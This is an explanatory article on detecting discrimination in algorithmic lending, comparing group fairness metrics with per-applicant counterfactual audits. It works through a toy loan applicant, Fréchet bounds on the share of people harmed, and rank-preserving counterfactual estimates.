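# Individual and group discrimination in algorithmic lending: what per-person counterfactual audits show and what group averages show

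## Two questions about a loan decision

In algorithmic lending, lenders use a statistical model instead of a loan officer's judgement to decide who gets a loan and on what terms. The model uses facts about an applicant, such as income, savings and past borrowing, to calculate a score that estimates how well the applicant would repay. The lender approves applicants whose score reaches a cutoff. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics, which researchers call protected attributes. Discrimination can mean disparate treatment (treating an applicant worse because of the attribute) or disparate impact (a neutral policy that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient business justification). An auditor can look for discrimination by comparing groups of applicants, or by working out what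 the decision on one applicant would have been if the attribute had made no difference.

Consider an invented lender. Ruth is 40, has 6,000 dollars in savings, and applied for a loan. Her score came out at 60, the cutoff was 70, and the lender refused her. Over the same year it decided 2,000 applications:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 | 450 |
| Approved, and repaid | 540 | 405 |
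| Refused | 400 | 550 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 160 | 220 |

Ruth wants to know whether the lender refused her because she is a woman. The table shows that women as a group fared worse than men, but some of the 550 refused women would have been refused even if they were men, and the table doesn't show which ones. Even equal approval rates would not rule out discrimination against Ruth, because the lender could have refused her over her gender and kept the rates equal by approving a less creditworthy woman.

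### Comparing groups

A group metric is a number that compares groups of applicants. Write $A$ for the protected attribute, $\hat Y = 1$ for an approval and $Y = 1$ for a loan that the applicant repays (or would have repaid). Demographic parity is the condition that the model's outputs have the same distribution in every group, which for approvals means

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = \text{woman}) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = \text{man}).$$

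The invented lender approves 45% of one group and 60% of the other, a gap of 15 percentage points. The adverse impact ratio divides one approval rate by the other, $0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75$. In US employment cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign, and Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) trace how the same statistic has been applied to credit in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*. The ratio's weakness is that a low value may reflect a difference in creditworthiness between the groups, as Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, their audit of a US online lender.

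Equal error rates take creditworthiness into account by requiring $P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, A)$ to be the same for both groups, both among people who would repay ($y = 1$) and among people who would default ($y = 0$). Here the lender approved 77% of the men who would repay but only 65% of the women who would. It also approved 20% of the men who would default and 12% of the women who would, so both kinds of error favoured men.

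Calibration instead conditions on the score. Among applicants with the same score, the share who repay should match the prediction in each group: $P(Y = 1 \mid \text{score} = s, A) = s$. Suppose the lender used only two grades, "approve", with a predicted repayment rate of 90%, and "refuse", with 40%. It would be perfectly calibrated, because among both men and women, 90% of approved applicants repay and 40% of refused applicants would have repaid. The same decisions therefore pass this group test and fail the others. When repayment rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, equal error rates and calibration cannot in general both hold, a result that *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) takes from earlier work.

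A real lender also never sees the last row of the table. A refused applicant has no repayment record on the loan she did not get, so the lender's error rates depend on estimates.

### Comparing one person with another, or with herself

Individual fairness is the requirement that a lender treat applicants alike if they are alike for the purpose of the decision. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made it exact. Suppose somebody has fixed a distance $d(x, y)$ between every two applicants, near 0 for people who are equally good prospects and near 1 for people who are nothing alike. Then the rule is

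$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y),$$

where $M(x)$ gives the probabilities of the outcomes that applicant $x$ faces and $D$ measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities lie. For a yes-or-no loan, $D$ can simply be the difference in the chance of approval, so two applicants at distance 0.05 may differ by at most five percentage points. An ordinary cutoff breaks the rule, since an applicant at 69.9 has no chance and one at 70.1 is certain of approval. Dwork and colleagues therefore work with randomised decisions.

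In very small samples, predictions can satisfy demographic parity but violate this condition. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) has a hiring table where men and women have the same predicted hiring rate, 0.33, but some similar candidates get dissimilar predictions.

Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply the distance between applicants, and they count access to it among the most challenging aspects of their framework. Ruth's case shows why it is difficult. If the distance is based on savings, the rule requires the lender to treat her like a man with 6,000 dollars. But if she has 6,000 dollars partly because she is a woman, that man may be the wrong person to compare her with.

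Kusner and colleagues compare Ruth with herself instead. Counterfactual fairness is the requirement that a person's prediction be the same had their protected attribute been different, with the attribute's effects on their other features carried through. To carry effects through, one needs a causal graph, a diagram of arrows stating which variables are assumed to influence which others. A four-variable graph for a loan could have these arrows:

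- gender → savings → repayment
- gender → repayment
- age → savings
- age → repayment

This graph simplifies one that Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023) drew for a German credit dataset in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*. Their graph also included the loan amount. They offered their arrows as an illustration and claimed no evidence for them, and the same is true of the arrows here.

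Savings is a mediator, a feature through which the protected attribute affects the outcome, but age is not, because gender does not change anyone's age. For mortgages, *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) lists debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio, income and credit score as mediators between race and the decision. The lender need not have caused the group differences in these features. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a prejudiced employer turns away a qualified applicant, who then has no job and a higher chance of default. A lender that correctly predicts the default passes on the effect of the employer's prejudice.

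To get numbers out of the graph, each arrow needs an equation. Let *man* be 1 for men and 0 for women, count savings in thousands of dollars, and let repayment be the percentage of instalments that a borrower pays on time:

$$\text{savings} = 0.2 \times \text{age} + 4 \times \text{man} + U$$

$$\text{repayment} = 34 + 0.5 \times \text{age} + \text{savings} + 8 \times \text{man} + V$$

$U$ and $V$ stand for everything else about a person. The 8 points cover routes that the application form does not record, such as pay rises after the loan begins. (These figures are a toy, and nobody has fitted them to the table above.) Suppose half the applicants are men, the two sexes have the same ages, and $U$ has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A lender that fits an ordinary regression to such data, leaving gender out, arrives at

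$$\text{score} = 36 + 0.3 \times \text{age} + 2 \times \text{savings},$$

which gives Ruth her 60. The weight on savings deserves a look. An extra thousand dollars raises repayment by one point, yet it raises the score by two. The second point is there because people with high savings are more often men, and men in this invented world repay more.

### Three answers for the same applicant

A counterfactual gap is a person's score in the comparison world minus their real score. Higher scores are better, so a positive gap means the person is worse off in the real world. *Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts the comparison-world score from the real one. Its fictional mortgage applicant, Amina, has a predicted repayment probability of 0.3 in the real world and 0.97 in a world without gender discrimination. Her privilege score is therefore −0.67, and her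 counterfactual gap is +0.67.

The simplest comparison, the **attribute flip**, changes only the protected attribute, or a signal of it such as a name, and keeps every other entry on the application. Ruth becomes a 40-year-old man with 6,000 dollars. Her score stays at 60, so her gap is zero. It would be zero for every applicant, whatever the data, because gender is not in the formula.

That is the usual situation in American consumer credit. Kumar and colleagues explain that Regulation B, which implements the 1974 Act, forbids lenders to ask about race or sex outside mortgage lending, with a narrow exception for self-testing. Coots and colleagues say that online lenders exclude protected characteristics from their models to comply with the law, and note that an audit which adjusts for all of such a model's inputs will correctly find no marginal effect of race or gender. A lender that reports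 a perfect result on an attribute flip has therefore confirmed what goes into its model but has not tested for effects that run through savings.

If the lender had included gender, the regression would have recovered the repayment equation itself. Ruth's score would still have been $34 + 20 + 6 = 60$, and she would still have been refused, but flipping her gender would now add 8 points. Leaving the attribute out can even do harm. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. One racial group also likes red cars but has no more accidents than anyone else, so pricing on the car alone overcharges that group. Adding race to the regression lets the insurer separate taste from aggression, which removes the unfairness.

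The flip is still popular because it is easy to run. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a wider version, which neutralises the inputs that stand in for a protected attribute and then runs the scorer again. It requires only the ability to query the system, not a similarity metric or a causal model. This version can detect an effect of gender even in a model that doesn't take gender as an input, but somebody has to decide which inputs are stand-ins, and Ruth's savings both reflect her gender and are a real reason to expect her to repay. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) also observes that flipping race while holding the postcode constant may produce a profile that hardly anyone in the population has.

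**The full counterfactual.** Here the mediators move as well. Write $\hat Y_{\text{man}}$ for the prediction that an applicant would get if the attribute were set to "man" and the consequences followed, and $\hat Y_{\text{woman}}$ likewise. For a woman whose other entries are $x$, the condition that Kusner and colleagues set is

$$P(\hat Y_{\text{man}} = y \mid x, \text{woman}) = P(\hat Y_{\text{woman}} = y \mid x, \text{woman})$$

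for every possible prediction $y$, and the same must hold for men. Probabilities come in because an application may not pin down all of a person's background factors, such as $U$ in the savings equation. The calculation takes three steps. First infer the background factors from what is known: the savings equation puts a 40-year-old woman at 8,000 dollars on average, Ruth has 6,000, so her $U$ is −2. Then set *man* to 1. Then recompute whatever depends on it, which gives savings of $8 + 4 - 2 = 10$ and a score of $36 + 12 + 20 = 68$. Her gap is +8. The lender's model is not counterfactually fair to Ruth, though it has never received her gender. At 68 it would still have refused her.

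Ignoring the causal links between features reduces a counterfactual test to changing the protected attribute and holding everything else fixed, as *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes of its own loan example. However, Rajamanickam cites a review of 414 articles from 2013 to 2024 that found no study applying counterfactual fairness to real credit data. The review attributed this to the difficulty of specifying the causal graph.

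The full counterfactual changes one person's gender and leaves society as it was. In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) instead keep Ruth a woman and imagine a fair world where gender has no effect on anyone's repayment, either directly or through mediators. Nobody has data from that world, so researchers alter real records to approximate it and train a new model on the result. Retraining matters because savings may predict repayment differently once gender no longer affects either one.

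If men's circumstances are the standard for everyone in the toy example, Ruth again has savings of 10, all applicants get the 8 points, and the new regression is $\text{score} = 42 + 0.5 \times \text{age} + \text{savings}$. Ruth scores 72, and the lender approves her.

| Comparison | Ruth's savings | Ruth's score | Counterfactual gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | 6,000 | 60 | – | Refused |
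| Attribute flip | 6,000 | 60 | 0 | Refused |
| Full counterfactual | 10,000 | 68 | +8 | Refused |
| Fair world | 10,000 | 72 | +12 | Approved |

*Privilege Scores* splits the fair-world gap in this way. Of Ruth's 12 points, 8 come from changing her savings under the old model and 4 from replacing the model. The old model's score for a 40-year-old man with 10,000 dollars is too low because, in the real data, a person with that profile is equally likely to be a woman or a man, so the score includes only half of the men's 8-point advantage.

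Ruth's 12-point gap depends on whose circumstances are used as the standard, though. If women's circumstances were the standard, every fair-world score would be 12 points lower, so Ruth's gap would be zero and men's scores would fall instead. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker consider the two standards equally valid and found that, in their experiments, the choice mainly shifted the overall level of scores. That shift can still change who gets a loan if the lender keeps its cutoff at 70.

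People also disagree about which comparison to make. Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that "the same person, but a man" describes anyone, and Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker prefer the fair world partly because it doesn't require changing a person's sex. Kusner and colleagues think it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, and treat changing them as shorthand for many smaller changes. People disagree, too, about which arrows are unfair. *What Is Fairness?* removes them all, on the ground that many laws forbid distinctions based on the attribute by any route. Others would remove only some. In the fictional case, Amina's bank replies that her gap comes from her career path, which it considers a valid reason to estimate a higher risk.

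A "counterfactual explanation", unlike any of these comparisons, tells an applicant what to change to be approved. It starts from the desired decision and searches for inputs that produce it. Ruth's would be that savings of 11,000 dollars would have brought her to 70. Such an explanation can be accurate without revealing anything about discrimination.

It is tempting to hope that a group metric could stand in for all this. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued as much in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*: a counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies parity, they claimed, and a trivial modification makes any algorithm with parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), one of the authors of the 2017 definition, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. The first claim holds for simple graphs and fails for others. Against the second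 he offers a score that measures each applicant against their own group,

$$\hat Y = \frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A},$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the group's average and standard deviation. If $X$ is savings and follows a bell curve in each group, men and women get identical distributions of scores, so parity holds. Whether the score is fair to Ruth depends on whether a woman 2,000 dollars below the women's average would, as a man, have been 2,000 below the men's. The toy equations assume so, by giving her the same $U$ in both worlds. Real data cannot confirm it, since they contain one savings figure for Ruth and never the other.

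## What a group average leaves open about individuals

Ruth's missing savings figure is an example of a general problem. A lender's records show the decision it made about each applicant, but not the decision it would have made if the applicant had belonged to another group. An audit can sometimes estimate how many people would have got a loan in that case. But the estimate is an average, and very different sets of individual outcomes can produce the same average.

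Another invented lender approves 600 of 1,000 Black applicants. An auditor works out that it would have approved 700 of the same people had they been white. The lender therefore refused at least 100 of them only because they are Black, and it could have refused as many as 400 for that reason.

### Counting the people behind an average

Sort the applicants by the two decisions they could get. Let $a$ be the share whom the lender would approve either way, $h$ the share it would approve only as white (the people harmed), $g$ the share it would approve only as Black (the people who gain), and $r$ the share it would refuse either way. The auditor's two rates give

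$$a + h = 0.70, \qquad a + g = 0.60, \qquad a + h + g + r = 1.$$

These three equations have four unknowns, so one share is free to vary. In terms of $a$, the others are $h = 0.70 - a$, $g = 0.60 - a$ and $r = a - 0.30$. No share can be negative, so $a$ lies between 0.30 and 0.60. The lender therefore refused between 10% and 40% of these applicants only because of race, and approved between 0% and 30% only because of it.

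| Out of 1,000 Black applicants | Fewest harmed | In between | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved either way | 600 | 450 | 300 |
| Refused only because of race | 100 | 250 | 400 |
| Approved only because of race | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| Refused either way | 300 | 150 | 0 |

All three columns fit the auditor's figures. Race decides the outcome for 100 people in the "fewest harmed" column and for 700 in the "most harmed" column. The average determines only the difference $h - g$, which is 10% in all three columns.

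Equal approval rates leave the harmed share just as uncertain. If the lender would approve 60% of these people as white and 60% as Black, then by the same algebra $a$, the share approved either way, is between 0.20 and 0.60, and the harmed share is between 0% and 40%. An equal number of people gain, so the average effect of race is zero.

For any approval rates $p_w$ (as white) and $p_b$ (as Black), the range is

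$$\max(0,\; p_w - p_b) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \min(p_w,\; 1 - p_b).$$

Statisticians call these limits Fréchet bounds. The lower bound holds because, if more people would be approved as white than as Black, the number harmed by being Black must be at least the difference. The upper bound holds because a harmed person must be both approved as white and refused as Black, so the harmed share cannot exceed either of those shares. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the same limits by treating the share of each type as an unknown and solving for the smallest and largest values that fit the data. They showed that the limits are sharp, meaning that they cannot be narrowed without another assumption or more data. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, applies them to experiments on websites and public programmes, where $h$ becomes the "fraction negatively affected" by a change.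 If half of users click under the old design and half under the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half the users stop clicking and the other half start.

An auditor who only wants to flip an attribute in an automated model doesn't need these bounds, because she can submit each person's file twice, changing only that attribute, and see both decisions. The bounds matter when changing the attribute would also have changed the rest of the file, because nobody has that second file. The 70% counterfactual approval rate is then hard to estimate too. If the auditor uses the approval rate of actual white applicants, she assumes that race caused every difference between the two groups.

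For a refusal picked at random, the same arithmetic puts the chance that race made the difference between 25% and 100%. The lender refused 40% of the 1,000, and at least 10% of the 1,000 would have got a loan as white, so the lower limit is $0.10 / 0.40$, or 25%. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant legally responsible when an exposure more than doubled the risk of an injury, which guarantees that the exposure was more likely than not the cause. A refusal rate of 40% instead of 30% falls well short of doubling, but that doesn't show that race probably made no difference to a particular refusal, because the chance could still be as high as 100%.

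### Assuming that nobody gains

A common way to get from a range to a single number is to assume that nobody gains, which here means that no applicant received a loan because they are Black. With $g = 0$, $a$ must be 0.60, and the harmed share narrows from between 10% and 40% to exactly 10%. The chance that race explains a given refusal becomes exactly 25%. Tian and Pearl, who call this assumption monotonicity, prove the result in general. Epidemiologists call the assumption "no prevention", meaning that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone.

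Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how the lender decides. In the version of Ruth's lender that included gender in its formula, becoming a man added 8 points to every woman's score, so no woman could lose by the change and the assumption held. It may fail if race interacts with other features in the model, or if the lender has many branches. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, point out that if one university department favours men and another favours women, the average direct effect of sex on admission can be zero even though both departments discriminate. Two branch managers with opposite prejudices could likewise cancel each other out in a bank's average.

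Data can sometimes refute the assumption that nobody gains by being Black. If the assumption holds, the approval rate in a mixed pool of applicants must lie between the rate if all of them applied as Black and the rate if all applied as white, with the all-Black rate no higher than the all-white rate. An auditor who has both ordinary records and an experiment can check this, but Tian and Pearl offer it as a necessary condition, so passing it does not establish that nobody gains. When the all-Black and all-white rates are equal, for example at 60%, assuming that nobody gains is the same as assuming that nobody loses, so the assumption presupposes that race changed no one's decision.

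### Splitting the average into smaller groups

More detail about applicants is a safer way to narrow the range. Suppose the lender with equal rates treats younger and older applicants differently:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Approved, if white | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Approved, as Black | 350 | 250 | 600 |
| Refused only because of race | 100 to 150 | 0 to 150 | 100 to 300 |

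The bottom row applies the formula to each age group and adds up the results. Without the split the harmed could number anywhere from 0 to 400. With it, at least 100 people lost a loan because of race, even though the overall rates are identical. Kallus proves that the tightest range available comes from doing this for every profile $x$ of background characteristics and averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; p_w(x) - p_b(x))\big] \;\le\; h \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\min(p_w(x),\; 1 - p_b(x))\big].$$

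Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, had also used such characteristics to narrow Tian and Pearl's limits.

Kallus tried the method on a French experiment that gave unemployed people standard benefits, publicly run counselling or privately run counselling. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would have slightly raised the share who found work within six months, so a policymaker looking at the average might well have made the change. The lower limit on the share of people harmed by the change was zero without background characteristics, but rose above zero when they were included, even after allowing for sampling error. Kallus could therefore show that some people would have found a job under the private programme and stayed unemployed under the public one, but not who they were.

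In a simulation, Kallus split people by background characteristics that he made steadily better at predicting outcomes, and the range shrank from "0% to 50%" to a single point at 25%. But he also proves that the range closes completely only if, for practically every profile, the outcome is certain under at least one of the two conditions. For example, if the lender would approve every white applicant with a given profile, then race explains every refusal of a Black applicant with that profile. Without such certainty, some doubt remains no matter how many applicants the auditor has, and even in a group of one person, the auditor can see only one of her two possible decisions.

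Between 100 and 150 of the under-40s in the table lost a loan and the others lost nothing, so the group's 20-point average loss does not describe what happened to any one of them. Kallus says that identifying the harmed people is impossible for the same reason that counting them is, but he suggests looking first in groups with a negative average effect.

The splitting must also use characteristics, such as age, that are not mediators. An audit that sorts people by their actual savings has a further problem, discussed with the ranges at the end of this section.

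### Whether parity could settle the matter

Rosenblatt and Witter claim that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity, which is surprising because a group average gives so little information about individuals. They support the claim with two theorems, one for each direction.

Rosenblatt and Witter's Theorem 5 runs from counterfactual fairness to parity. Take the equality that counterfactual fairness requires for a woman with profile $x$, and average it over all the women. One side becomes the distribution of the predictions women really get. The other becomes the distribution of the predictions these women would get as men:

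$$P(\hat Y = y \mid \text{woman}) = P(\hat Y_{\text{man}} = y \mid \text{woman}).$$

Parity compares women with actual men, so the proof needs one more step. If people's background factors are independent of gender, the women set to "man" match the actual men as a group, and the right-hand side equals $P(\hat Y = y \mid \text{man})$. Rosenblatt and Witter treat this independence as part of the definition of counterfactual fairness, because they hold that a person's underlying merit should not depend on a protected attribute.

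Silva accepts the theorem for the simplest causal structure, in which the protected attribute and independent background factors produce the features and the predictor uses only those features, but he rejects it as a general statement. Suppose the women who apply to Ruth's lender are younger on average than the men, and a score uses only age. Changing an applicant's gender does not change her age, so the score is counterfactually fair. But it fails parity because the women as a group are younger. Versions of counterfactual fairness that rule out only some paths from the attribute also have no simple connection with parity.

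Whether the 1973 Berkeley admissions data are consistent with counterfactual fairness depends on which version of the definition is used. The university's graduate school admitted about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The first statisticians to study the figures found no significant difference within departments and attributed the overall gap to women tending to apply to the departments that were hardest to enter. Bhadane and colleagues show that in this case the basic version of counterfactual fairness implies parity between men's and women's admission rates, so the admissions fail it. Another version permits sex to affect admission through the choice of department. Testing that version amounts to comparing men and women within each department, and the data do not contradict it.

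Rosenblatt and Witter's own experiment depends on the independence step too. They applied two methods from the 2017 paper on counterfactual fairness to records of law students, then tested whether predictions had the same distribution across four groups defined by race and sex. The method that estimates each student's underlying knowledge from a full causal model passed (p = 0.95). The other method subtracts from each grade or test score the part that race and sex explain, and predicts from the remainder. It failed, with a p-value of about $6 \times 10^{-15}$. Both methods ostensibly satisfy counterfactual fairness, but the remainders were not independent of race and sex. Silva responds that a method can be called counterfactually fair only if its causal model is right.

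Theorem 4 derives counterfactual fairness from parity in a short proof. The proof takes any predictor that satisfies parity and defines the applicant's background factor as that predictor's output, $u = \hat Y'$. A new predictor then outputs $u$. Parity makes $u$ independent of the protected attribute, as required. Changing the attribute doesn't change a background factor, so the new prediction stays the same and the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

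Applied to Ruth, the construction would take whatever score a parity-satisfying lender gave her, call it a fixed fact about her, and conclude that it would have been the same had she been a man. Silva calls the error reification: the proof treats a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause. Rosenblatt and Witter concede that the causal model in their proof is trivial. They also say that they consider a setting where they may build a causal model of their choice, and they cite earlier work showing that a parity-satisfying predictor can fail once somebody else specifies the model. Read that way the theorem is true, but it is of no use to an auditor. A causal graph for a loan is a claim about how applicants came by their savings, and an auditor can't pick the one that clears the lender. (Rosenblatt and Witter also found that counterfactual fairness can conflict with keeping applicants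 in the same order within their group.)

### A correlation that no experiment reveals

Silva's counterexample to Theorem 4 shows what parity leaves out. In it, each person has two potential features: $X_0$, the value they would have as a member of group 0, and $X_1$, the value they would have as a member of group 1. For a loan, these might be the person's savings as a woman and as a man, in standardised units. Both features follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\rho$ is their correlation across people.

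With averages of 0 and standard deviations of 1, Silva's score is simply the feature itself, and it satisfies parity whatever $\rho$ is. But for a member of group 0 with the value $x$, the other potential feature follows

$$X_1 \mid X_0 = x \;\sim\; N(\rho x,\; 1 - \rho^2),$$

a bell curve with mean $\rho x$ and variance $1 - \rho^2$. Consider someone with $x = 1.5$, and a lender that approves scores of 1 or more:

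| Correlation $\rho$ | Mean score in the other group | Standard deviation | Average counterfactual gap | Chance of refusal in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 | −0.75 | 61% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 84% |

At $\rho = 1$ the person has the same score in both worlds, and the lender is counterfactually fair to everybody. This is rank preservation, the assumption that people keep the same relative position within the distribution in both worlds. At $\rho = 0$ the score of 1.5 does not help predict the score the person would have had in the other group. Somebody with a score of −1.5 has the opposite gap, so the gaps cancel and the group average remains zero.

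Varying $\rho$ also reproduces the range from the start of this section. Suppose the lender approves 60% of each group. At $\rho = 1$, it refuses nobody because of group membership. At $\rho = 0$, the two decisions are independent, so 24% of applicants ($0.4 \times 0.6$) are refused a loan they would have got in the other group. At $\rho = -1$, where the applicants who rank highest in one group would rank lowest in the other, the share is 40%.

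Even an ideal experiment could not reveal $\rho$, the correlation between $X_0$ and $X_1$. Suppose researchers could do the impossible and assign group membership at random before birth. People assigned to group 0 would show the distribution of $X_0$, and the others would show the distribution of $X_1$, so the researchers could learn both averages and both spreads as precisely as they liked. But measuring the correlation requires both values for the same person, and each person would show only one. Silva makes the same point with equations. A feature can be written as the group's effect plus a personal term that is the same in every group, like $U$ in the toy equation for Ruth's savings, or the personal term can differ from group to group. He calls the difference "undetectable by experiment", although it decides whether a predictor is counterfactually fair.

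Silva quotes the 2017 paper that proposed counterfactual fairness. "Counterfactual Fairness" warned that counterfactual assumptions are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, and recommended treating them as provisional conjectures. Silva also cites the statistician Philip Dawid, who considers such assumptions metaphysical and often unnecessary but accepts that some questions need them. One of those questions is whether Ruth would have got the loan as a man, and Silva suggests answering questions like this with a range.

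### Ranges instead of a single answer

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) showed in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* when data can give only a range for a person's counterfactual prediction. If the causal graph is known and no hidden factor influences two or more of its variables, this happens exactly when the profile used to describe the person contains a mediator. Ruth's profile contains one, her savings.

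Their method for such cases considers every value the mediator might have taken. To bound Ruth's chance of approval had she been a man, it calculates the chance for a 40-year-old man at each possible level of savings and uses the lowest and highest as the bounds. These bounds give an interval for the gap between her real and counterfactual chances, which the auditor compares with a tolerance, such as five percentage points. The model is fair to people with her profile if the whole interval is inside the tolerance, and unfair to them if the whole interval is outside. If the interval is only partly inside, the auditor cannot tell from the data whether the model is fair to them.

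Wu, Zhang and Wu tested this on 100,000 artificial records from a causal model they had built, so they knew the true values. For three of four profiles, the interval was enough to prove unfairness. One of these ran from 0.18 to 0.47, with a true value of 0.467. The fourth interval was inconclusive, running from −0.08 to 0.15 with a true value of −0.04. They also tested a method from the 2017 paper that assumes personal terms are added on, as in Ruth's equations. The artificial data violated that assumption, and for one profile the resulting "fair" classifier switched from certain refusal to certain approval when the attribute changed. Their own classifier kept every interval within the tolerance, but on census income data it was 69% accurate, compared with 77% for an ordinary model.

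Taking the extremes over all mediator values gives wider intervals than necessary, because some values are rare. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) finds the tightest intervals by generalising the table of four types. However complicated a person's background is, it matters only through how she would respond to each input, and with yes-or-no variables there are finitely many ways to respond. One attribute and one decision give the four types in the table. The method searches every mix of types that reproduces the observed data for the smallest and largest effect. On the census data, with a tolerance of ten points, the older method classified the outcome as unfair for three of eight profiles and fair for one, and left four undecided. The newer method classified one more profile as unfair, leaving three undecided.

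The program also works when hidden factors influence several variables at once, but its intervals may then be too wide to be informative. In one such simulation, all four intervals were exactly 1 wide. One ran from −0.45 to 0.55, where the true value was 0.15.

A more detailed profile can make the interval even wider. In the toy equations, Ruth's lender approves a 40-year-old who has at least 11,000 dollars, and 69% of 40-year-old men do. Among 40-year-old women whose savings are below the women's average, the Fréchet bounds put the share who would reach 11,000 dollars as men between 38% and 100%. Among 40-year-old women with 6,000 dollars, Ruth's exact profile, the range is 0% to 100%, because so few women match it that all of them, or none, could be among the 69%. Her 8-point gap in the full counterfactual came entirely from the assumption that she would keep the same $U$.

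Later methods require less knowledge of the causal graph. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) use an algorithm to infer possible graphs from the data, discard those that conflict with background knowledge, and sample causal models that fit what remains. They tried it on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. For women with at most two prior charges and a misdemeanour, they estimated that being a man would raise the chance of a high score by 8 to 47 percentage points. For women with more than two prior charges and a felony, they estimated that it would lower the chance by 2 to 41 points. The intervals for the other two profiles included zero.

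Rho and colleagues found that race had an effect of exactly zero because their graph had no arrows leading from race to the score, directly or through other variables. Yet Black defendants were about 25 points more likely than others to get a high score. Rho and colleagues attribute the whole difference to unmeasured factors associated with race, and argue that an auditor should still regard it as unfair. An interval of this sort gives the range of effects consistent with the data if the graph is correct. If the graph is wrong, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true effect.

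Researchers are still working on the underlying bounds. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives formulas for more than two groups and more than two outcomes, which a lender needs if it can also approve an application at a higher interest rate. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens Tian and Pearl's bounds for an auditor who is confident about only some of the arrows in the causal diagram.

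## Why the order of affected people changes between worlds

After choosing a comparison world, an auditor can estimate each applicant's counterfactual gap and rank applicants from largest gap to smallest. *Privilege Scores*, by Bothmann and colleagues, proposes using such estimates to find people who qualify for affirmative action, and a lender could use them to decide whom to compensate. But choosing a different comparison world may put other people at the top of the ranking, even if the average gap stays the same.

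Suppose a lender's score is income in thousands of dollars, plus 10 points for adequate savings. P, a woman who earns $42,000 and has inadequate savings, scores 42. Q, a woman who earns $38,000 and has adequate savings, scores 48. One auditor believes that gender has affected women's savings but not their pay. In her equal-savings world, P gains 10 points and Q gains none, because Q's savings were already adequate. Another auditor believes that gender has affected women's pay but not their savings. In his equal-pay world, higher income adds 2 points to P's score and 8 to Q's. P is therefore more affected in the first auditor's world and Q in the second's, although the scoring formula is the same in every world.

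| | P's score | Q's score | P's gap | Q's gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | 42 | 48 | – | – | – |
| Equal savings | 52 | 48 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Equal pay | 44 | 56 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Equal savings and pay | 54 | 56 | 12 | 8 | 10 |

Ranking the women by score shows who is the better prospect in each world. Q is ahead in the real world and the equal-pay world, but P is ahead in the equal-savings world. Ranking them by gap shows who lost more, which is P if gender affected savings and Q if it affected pay. With a cutoff of 50, the lender refuses both women in the real world. It would approve only P in the equal-savings world and only Q in the equal-pay world, so the two auditors disagree about which woman was denied a loan because of her gender.

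The two rankings can also point in opposite directions within one world. With both effects removed, P has lost more than Q but still scores lower. A person's score in the comparison world is their real score $s$ plus their gap $g$, so P overtakes Q exactly when

$$g_P - g_Q > s_Q - s_P.$$

Q starts 6 points ahead of P. In the equal-savings world, P's gap is 10 points larger than Q's, so P overtakes her. With both effects removed, P's gap is only 4 points larger, so Q stays ahead. If everyone had the same gap, the order would not change.

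### Carrying a rank into the fair world

P's and Q's gaps are invented. To estimate gaps from real records, Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker use what they call rank-preserving interventional distributions. The idea is that a woman keeps her standing. If 16% of women her age have savings as low as hers, then in the fair world she gets the savings that put a man her age at the same point among men. For Ruth, the 40-year-old with 6,000 dollars, the procedure goes like this:

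1. Fit one model that predicts women's savings from their age, and another that does the same for men. In the toy equations, the predictions at 40 are 8,000 dollars for women and 12,000 for men.
2. Subtract the prediction from each person's actual savings. Ruth's remainder, or residual, is −2,000.
3. Find the rank of her residual among all the women's residuals. About 16% of women have one as low as hers.
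4. Find the residual with the same rank among men. If men's savings vary as much as women's, it is also −2,000.
5. Add it to the men's prediction, which gives Ruth $12{,}000 - 2{,}000 = 10{,}000$ dollars.

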